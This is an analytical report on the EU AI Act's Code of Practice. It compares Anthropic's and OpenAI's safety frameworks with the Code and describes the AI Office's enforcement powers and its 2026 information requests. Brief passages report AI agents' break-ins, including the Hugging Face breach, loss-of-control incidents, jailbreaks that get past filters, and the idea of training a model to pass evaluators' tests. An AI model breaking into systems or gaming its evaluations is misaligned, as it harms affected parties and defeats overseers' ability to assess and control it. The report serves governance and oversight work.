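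As signatories of the Code, both companies have nevertheless promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. A signatory that used the testing exclusion to avoid reporting an incident might not be breaking the law, but it could no longer claim to follow the Code in full.

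## How developers' own frameworks compare with the Code

Well before the Code existed, the largest developers were promising to test their models and hold back dangerous ones. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had similar frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts these frameworks among the foundations of later regulation, including the EU AI Act. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, it likewise described the Frameworks that the Code requires as building on the RSP. But a company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes, and Anthropic has since removed the promise that most resembled the Code.

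### Voluntary policies and compliance documents

| Developer | Voluntary framework | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, September 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 1.1, July 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 |

The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks described here are the versions in force in November 2025, and the companies may have revised them since. Microsoft and Amazon have also published frameworks. Meta refused to sign the Code, as CSET notes, so it can keep its framework unchanged if it satisfies Article 55 by other means. Mistral AI signed, so it must give the AI Office a Framework for any systemic-risk model, but it doesn't have to publish the full text.

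Anthropic and OpenAI have each added a second document for regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It kept the RSP as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework the following May, applying parts of the Preparedness Framework to the Californian law and the EU Code.

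Anyone checking compliance with the Code should therefore start with the Framework that the company gave the AI Office. Removing a promise from a voluntary policy doesn't breach the Code if the Framework still contains that promise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than the RSP and claims that it has no binding provisions on internally deployed models. If he is right, that document can't be Anthropic's whole Framework under the Code, because Measure 4.2 also covers development and use. Anthropic could cover internal deployment in another document that only the AI Office sees.

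OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the text dates to 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra had made stronger monitoring and containment during training more urgent. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which a less careful competitor can avoid.

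### How much was already in place

Stelling and colleagues compared public documents from more than a dozen companies with the Code's third draft. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety and security measures.

This shows that the drafters didn't invent most of the Code, but it is weaker evidence of how widespread the practices were. The study covered more than twelve companies, so a measure could reach five even if over half of them had published nothing about it. A passage could count as relevant without meeting the measure's standard, and the researchers didn't check whether companies did what they had written. Since then, companies have rewritten several of the frameworks, and the drafters have rewritten the Code.

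CSET's assessment from the same month is compatible with this conclusion, even though it describes the chapter as going "far beyond current industry practices". Many companies had written something about testing for dangerous capabilities, but CSET cites a report in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive tests for risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

Later, in November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks with the measures in the final Code. Its three documents, *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), list frameworks for the five developers in the table above but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The comparison is now out of date for Anthropic because it used version 2.2 of the RSP, which still contained the pledge to pause.

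### Anthropic and OpenAI against the Code

In this table, "commitment" means a published promise, "practice" means something the company has done, and "unclear" means that its public statements don't settle the point.

| The Code's demand | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Commitment: all four specified risks in the compliance framework, but neither cyber offence nor manipulation among the RSP's thresholds | Commitment: biological and chemical harm, cyber offence and AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, but not persuasion |
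| Measurable tiers | Commitment: tiers in the compliance framework; the RSP relies more on argument | Commitment: measurable thresholds |
| Safety margin | Unclear: the RSP dropped its numerical buffer in 2024 | Unclear |
| External evaluation | Practice: tests by AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR; commitment: outside review of risk reports in some cases | Practice: tests by AISI, METR and Apollo Research |
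| Security target | Commitment: at least its existing "ASL-3" protections | Unclear which attackers its controls should stop |
| Incident reporting | Commitment: a response process; practice: briefed the Commission in July 2026 | Practice: reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office |
| Governance | Commitment: the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk reports and inform the board | Practice: an advisory group reviews risks, but leadership can override it |
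| Condition for not proceeding | Commitment: the RSP requires delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Commitment: no deployment without sufficient safeguards, with a clause about competitors |

The Code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in advance, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company therefore prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low, which avoids relying on a test that later turns out to be poor.

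The RSP's threshold for automated research shows the difficulty. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the speed would make it 81 times more effective, because two years' progress would happen in one.

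This definition can be tested in principle, but only after months of faster progress, and it measures the pace of the whole field rather than what one model can do. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A signatory would need an additional tier that it can test before release, such as one based on the share of a fixed set of research tasks that a model completes.

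Anthropic once had something close to the Code's safety margin. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy required a sixfold buffer, so that a model would remain well below a dangerous threshold after substantial further scaling. Anthropic removed the number in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right buffer. That reason would not be enough for a signatory to the Code, because the Code's margin exists to allow for uncertain tests. Anthropic also disclosed that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that one round finished three days late. This disclosure resembles the record of departures that the Code now requires.

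The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for covering misalignment during internal use. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Even a measurable threshold can have little effect if any plausible safeguard is enough once a model crosses it.

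Anthropic's framework also differs from the Code on security. Since May 2025, its ASL-3 standard has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat comes mainly from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than theft. A Security Goal under the Code must cover insiders, so a signatory could use this argument to decide how much protection it needs against them, but not to exclude them.

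### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a persuasion category. Its highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. The 2025 version has no such category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the framework covers only risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms", and that persuasion doesn't fit it. thezvi agrees that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

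OpenAI's position is coherent because the damage from manipulation, unlike that from a nerve agent attack, is usually spread across many people and hard to trace to one model. But a model that deceived a head of government during a military crisis could cause severe harm on almost any definition. Signatories can't use OpenAI's argument to leave manipulation out, because the Code makes it one of the four risks they must all assess.

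Anthropic's compliance framework seems to have caught up with the Code on manipulation. The company's December 2025 announcement, which was mainly about SB 53, didn't mention manipulation among the risks the framework covers. By July 2026, Anthropic had added it to the list. The thresholds in the RSP still cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. By contrast, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's voluntary framework includes a threshold for harmful manipulation.

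What the public learns about a risk depends partly on which document covers it. Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but each report has to cover only the RSP's three kinds of threat. The company could therefore assess manipulation thoroughly for the AI Office and publish very little about it.

A signatory also needs a measurable tier for manipulation. OpenAI's old definition would be hard to use, because nobody can ethically test whether a model gets people to ruin themselves. A company could instead run a milder trial, in which the tier might begin, for example, where the share of participants who change their real charitable donations is 10 percentage points higher after talking with the model than after talking with professional fundraisers. That would test persuasion of the general public but not deception of a minister over several months, so the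 company would also need to simulate that scenario.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". This commitment is close to Measure 4.2 of the Code. After more than two years with the policy, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

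The new RSP justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so one company's pause may not reduce it. If the most careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the most careful would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

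The RSP still requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
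- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then at least match their safety.

If one reckless competitor is close behind, neither commitment applies. Anthropic has clarified that it can still pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but the decision is its own. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. If that part is the threshold for automated research, whether Anthropic must delay now depends largely on how it assesses its competitors.

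The old pledge was also weak, because the company could rewrite it before it became hard to keep, and did. The new RSP is more open in some respects. Its Risk Reports must state the absolute level of risk, even when Anthropic thinks its contribution is small, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misalignment as a series of claims with a section on limitations, so outsiders can challenge each step. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. A Model Report under the Code contains a similar argument, but the public may never see it.

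Calvin's criticisms include the abandoned pledge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a list of costly decisions the company had made, including a delay to its Mythos model. Those decisions show that the company is sometimes willing to hold back, but they don't oblige it to do so again.

Measure 4.2 covers risks "stemming from the model" and has no exception for a company whose pause would achieve little. Anthropic can drop the pledge from its voluntary policy and still follow the Code, as long as it applies the Code's stricter rule to every model the Code covers. Compliance would be harder to defend if a Risk Report admitted a high absolute risk but justified release because competitors' models are just as dangerous. The AI Office could then ask how Anthropic had found the same risk acceptable in its Model Report.

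Anthropic's best answer would be that a risk "stems from" a model only if the model adds to it. Suppose five companies offer equally good hacking models, and attackers using them cause €500 million of harm a year. Without any such model, the harm would be €50 million. If one company withdraws its model, attackers switch to the other four and the harm stays at €500 million. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its model adds nothing, although together the five models add €450 million a year.

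The Code doesn't specify which baseline to use. It allows this kind of reasoning in one place, where it exempts a model from the security duties if a better one is available for download. But its rule for similarly safe models weighs against such reasoning, because a dangerous rival wouldn't qualify as the reference model. Given the Code's aim of mitigating systemic risk, a signatory should report both figures and shouldn't base its decision on the smaller one alone.

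### Clauses tied to competitors' conduct

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework allows this only if OpenAI judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the adjustment publicly, and remains more protective than the other developer.

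The conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but they compare OpenAI with its competitor, while the Code requires the model's own risk to be acceptable. Suppose a company's criteria allow expert attackers to get past its filter in at most 4% of attempts, and its filter currently lets through 2%. A competitor then releases an equally capable model with no filter. Under the Code, the company could loosen its filter to 4%, perhaps to block fewer legitimate requests, but not to 10%, even though it would still be far more protective than the competitor.

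The company also can't assume that the competitor's release makes its own model safer. Some attackers will switch to the competitor's unguarded model, but others may use it to write jailbreaks for the company's guarded one. The company would have to reassess the risk before changing anything.

Anthropic's provision on "marginal risk" allows the company to justify going ahead partly by the risks that other developers' models already pose. This is its equivalent of a clause that lowers safeguards when a competitor does, though it has no express clause of that kind. If this justification plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. These are useful checks on a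 bad argument, but a risk can still be unacceptable after the board approves the report.

Conversely, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort under the RSP to match it, though not necessarily delay a release. The Code can be stricter, because a signatory often has to adopt at least the state of the art, even if the safeguard would cost it more than it cost the competitor.

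A signatory can probably keep a competitor clause in its Framework, because the AI Office did not require signatories to remove marginal-risk clauses when it warned about them in July 2026. But the Code gives the AI Office no power to waive Measure 4.2, so a company can use the clause only while the risk remains acceptable under its own criteria. To accept more risk than that, the company would have to change those criteria and justify the change in its Framework, and a competitor's carelessness is not evidence that a higher risk is acceptable.

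## How the AI Office checks and enforces compliance

A signatory decides whether its model's risks are acceptable, but the European Commission can question that decision, test the model and order the company to take it off the market. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission may supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office. A national authority that needs these powers for its own tasks must ask the Commission to use them.

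The European Commission's *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* give the wording of most of the powers.

| Step | Condition | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | None | The company explains or changes what it does |
| Alert from the Scientific Panel (Article 90) | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model qualifies as a systemic-risk model | The Commission may use its other powers to assess the matter |
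| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission asks for documents required by the Act, or needs other information to assess compliance | The company must supply the information |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk; it must first consult the AI Board | The company must give access to the model |
| Measures (Article 93) | They are necessary and appropriate; a request for mitigation also needs an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern | The company must comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
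| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers as designed to escalate in sequence. Most cases will probably go that way, but the law doesn't always require it. The Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without first requesting information, and Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before a restriction or recall.

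### Dialogue, complaints and alerts

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". The AI Office has held them since 2025 and planned to continue or intensify them after its formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026. For example, an official might ask why a company gave its hacking tests a smaller budget than a criminal group would have, and the company might rerun the tests. Such a dialogue is faster than a formal procedure, but the public can't see what the Office asked or what the company promised.

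Companies that build AI systems on a model can also complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts their complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A bank could use it if a provider ignored the bank's repeated warnings that the model was leaking account details. Mondaq notes that such a complaint doesn't establish liability, but can give the Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry.

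Employees can use the whistleblower tool. Members of the public have a separate Complaint Tool, which covers only AI systems that the Office supervises, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has only reason to suspect a risk. At least a simple majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. If five biologists on the panel notice a danger, they have to convince 26 colleagues, many of them from other fields. That should prevent frivolous alerts, but it could be slow in an emergency. The biologists can still raise the matter informally, and the Commission doesn't need an alert to act.

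### Requests for information and evaluations

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants and the deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write.

Suppose a company's Model Report states that expert testers got past its filter in 4 of 200 attempts. The Office could request all 200 transcripts and the testers' qualifications. If the company kept transcripts of only the four successful attempts, the Office couldn't judge how hard the testers had tried in the other 196. It would then have grounds to run its own tests of the filter.

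The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules for evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must specify the access it wants and the time limit. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. This access can be as broad as that of the company's own employees. By comparison, Anthropic does not give even the METR staff who work in its offices access to its model's architecture.

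The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could learn from the evaluators' prompts which weakness they suspect, and might train the model to pass that test. But the logs also help the company notice an intruder who has stolen an evaluator's password. The regulation allows the Commission to have logs disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so the two sides could agree that the Commission will keep its own log.

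The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. When assessing their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the company or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, so the Commission would have to weigh those agreements before appointing either to test an OpenAI model in 2027. The agreements don't automatically disqualify them, but a strict approach to independence would exclude much of the small group of organisations with the right experience. The company can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

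### Orders to reduce a risk or withdraw a model

Before it requests a measure under Article 93, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the company that provides the model. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. For instance, a company might promise to restrict access to its model's hacking capabilities to vetted customers within 30 days. If it broke that promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

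Point (a) of Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but does not mention Article 55, which sets out the additional duties for systemic-risk models. The Omnibus has not closed this gap.

Suppose a company releases a model without adequately testing it for biological risk, and the Office wants it to do the tests. As worded, point (a) doesn't cover this. Point (b) allows the Commission to request mitigation, but only after the Office has evaluated the model itself and found serious cause for concern. Point (c) allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw the model without meeting either condition. On a literal reading, the Commission can therefore impose the harshest measure more easily than the mildest. But it would struggle to show that withdrawing a model over a minor breach was "necessary and appropriate", so it would probably seek a voluntary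 promise or threaten a fine.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as stopping a model from reaching the market. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the Act. In the earlier example of the employee who reported skipped biological tests, the Commission could order the company to delay the release if her evidence was good and the danger serious.

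A company might challenge such an order in court. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, but Articles 90 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that it is only regulating how it uses its existing power to restrict a model. The Commission would be wise to cite Article 93 in the order as well, because Article 101 provides for fines when a company ignores a measure under Article 93.

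### The company's right to respond

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. These rights apply where the AI Act doesn't provide more specific ones (recital reproduced in Springlex, 2024). In general, an authority must give its reasons, explain how to appeal, and allow at least ten working days for comments before it imposes a measure, unless the case is too urgent.

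Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company can then ask to see the Commission's file, but generally only named outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted documents. For example, if the Commission relied on a competitor's Model Report to show that a company's risk tier was unusually high, the company's outside experts could normally examine that report, but its own head of research could not. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for the people who know the model best to answer the accusation.

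The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Requests for information and certain other steps restart this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a company released a model on 28 June 2027 and finished the required tests three months late, it could face a fine as late as September 2037. Under the Code, it may start deleting its records on the model in June 2037, so it should keep them a little longer.

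### How large a fine could be

| Worldwide turnover in the previous year | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

Below €500 million in turnover, the fixed amount of €15 million is higher than 3% of turnover, so a company with €300 million in turnover could be fined up to 5% of it. These amounts are maximums, and the Commission must set each fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

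The Commission can fine a company for breaching the rules themselves, and also for failing to answer a request for information, giving misleading answers, refusing access to its model or ignoring a measure under Article 93. In each case, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

The maximum fine for a large company equals about 11 days of revenue. Suppose a company with €20 billion in turnover skips four weeks of testing to release a model early, and the model raises its sales by 20%. The early release adds about €307 million in revenue. The maximum fine of €600 million would exceed that. A fine of €200 million would not, though it could exceed the profit left after costs. An order to withdraw the model for several months could be a stronger deterrent than either fine.

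### The first requests, August to December 2026

The Commission first used its formal powers in the last week of August 2026, when it sent requests for information to model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mätzler's firm also represents model providers.

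One set of requests asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The other concerned safety and security and went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received one, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. The questions covered:

- security, including how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, and how they protect their buildings and equipment;
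- external evaluation, including how much access outside testers get and what companies do with safety recommendations from outside;
- monitoring, meaning how companies watch what people do with a model after its release.

Companies' public documents reveal little about any of these areas. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer. Mondaq explains that when the AI Office supervises AI systems under Article 75, it can send either a simple request, which the recipient may ignore, or a binding decision. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* applies the same distinction to the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that the letters' form isn't public.

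Article 91, however, makes no such distinction for models. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 makes failure to comply a ground for a fine, so a reply is mandatory despite the letter's title. Euractiv reports that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one before it imposes a fine. The Act doesn't require a second letter, but sending one would make it hard for the company to claim that it had overlooked the first.

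On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she also cited loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organisations. In Dublin on 14 October, she confirmed that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She didn't name the recipients in either speech, but Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and that the AI Office had found that the documents they had voluntarily handed over were insufficient.

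After OpenAI and Anthropic replied, the Commission sent them more specific questions on 6 November about their agents' break-ins. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which of them happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, even an honest answer could be incomplete, and the Office may need to examine the companies' logs.

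Requests for information come before any formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, and Virkkunen described opening investigations as a possible next step. Several news reports already call this an investigation, which is fair in the everyday sense. By early December, no finding of a breach or fine against either company had become public.

### Signatories and companies that don't sign

According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. This gives the AI Office a common list of what to check. For example, it can look up when a signatory should have confirmed its Framework and ask for the document if it hasn't arrived.

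A company that doesn't sign the Code, such as Meta, must show that it has other adequate means of complying with Article 55. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they comply.

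| Question | Signatory | Company that hasn't signed |
|---|---|---|
| What does the Office compare the company's conduct with? | The Code's commitments, and ultimately Article 55 | Article 55, using the company's own explanation of its measures |
| Which reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents? | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay" |
| How can the company justify a different method? | Under the Code's rules on alternatives | By showing that the method is adequate under the Act |
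| Can the Code affect a fine? | Yes, the Commission must take the company's commitments into account | There are no commitments under the Code to consider |

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. Article 55 requires evaluations and adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify who must carry them out. The requirement to use outsiders comes from the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code could propose an internal testing team that reports directly to the board and whose pay doesn't depend on releases. It would have to show that this team is as likely as an outsider to find and report a problem. If the Office shares Virkkunen's view, the company will find that hard to do.

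Article 101 doesn't specify whether signing the Code should lower a fine. A company that honestly tried to follow the Code but misjudged a difficult test would have a good case for leniency. One that signed and then ignored a deadline might be fined more than a company that never signed, because it clearly knew what it had promised.

### Whether the Office has enough experts

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to these two teams, the combined staff would grow from 72 to 110.

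The safety team could evaluate only a few models at a time. If it assigned four specialists to each of the four specified risks, one model would take 16 people. If it also allowed the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most tests, two models would occupy 32 of its 38 members for at least four weeks, and the team would have little time left to read Model Reports or incident reports from other companies.

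The AI Office can get help from outside experts. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, has become its Lead Scientific Adviser. In 2025, the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, divided into subjects such as CBRN risks and cyber offence. Contractors can build tests in advance, which would help the Office evaluate a model quickly when it needs to.

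The Scientific Panel adds expertise that the Office would find hard to hire. The European Commission describes the panel's members as specialists in areas such as model evaluation, cyber offence and the security of AI companies. They met on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models and self-improving AI systems. But most of them work in academia and serve renewable two-year terms, so the Office can't use them as permanent testing staff.

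The panel also includes Abate himself, as well as Samwald and Bengio, who helped write the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Their knowledge is useful, but the Office should also seek advice from people who had no part in writing or applying the rules.

### The dispute over early penalties

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would lose credibility if the Commission didn't impose penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to shape enforcement for years. She wants the Office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and to examine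 biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a visible disaster.

Industry's main objection is legal uncertainty. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created uncertainty for developers and went beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. The dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing partly supports the objection about uncertainty, since a company should be able to tell in advance which rules apply to it.

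The US government's objections are broader. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* warns that the new AI powers could also worsen the Commission's tense relationship with large American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the largest developers are American, so even a well-founded fine may look like discrimination to the US government. The Commission's best response is to ask European developers such as Mistral AI the same questions and publish as much of its reasoning as confidentiality allows.

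The Commission's choice of first case matters more than how soon it brings one, though the civil-society groups are right that a power it never uses will deter nobody. To impose a fine over the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission would have to show that the Act covered the test, and losing in court could weaken later cases. A company that ignored a request for information or knowingly gave a false answer would be a much better first target, because the Commission wouldn't have to prove what counts as state-of-the-art testing or an acceptable risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered their first requests, so the Office must now check whether those answers were complete.
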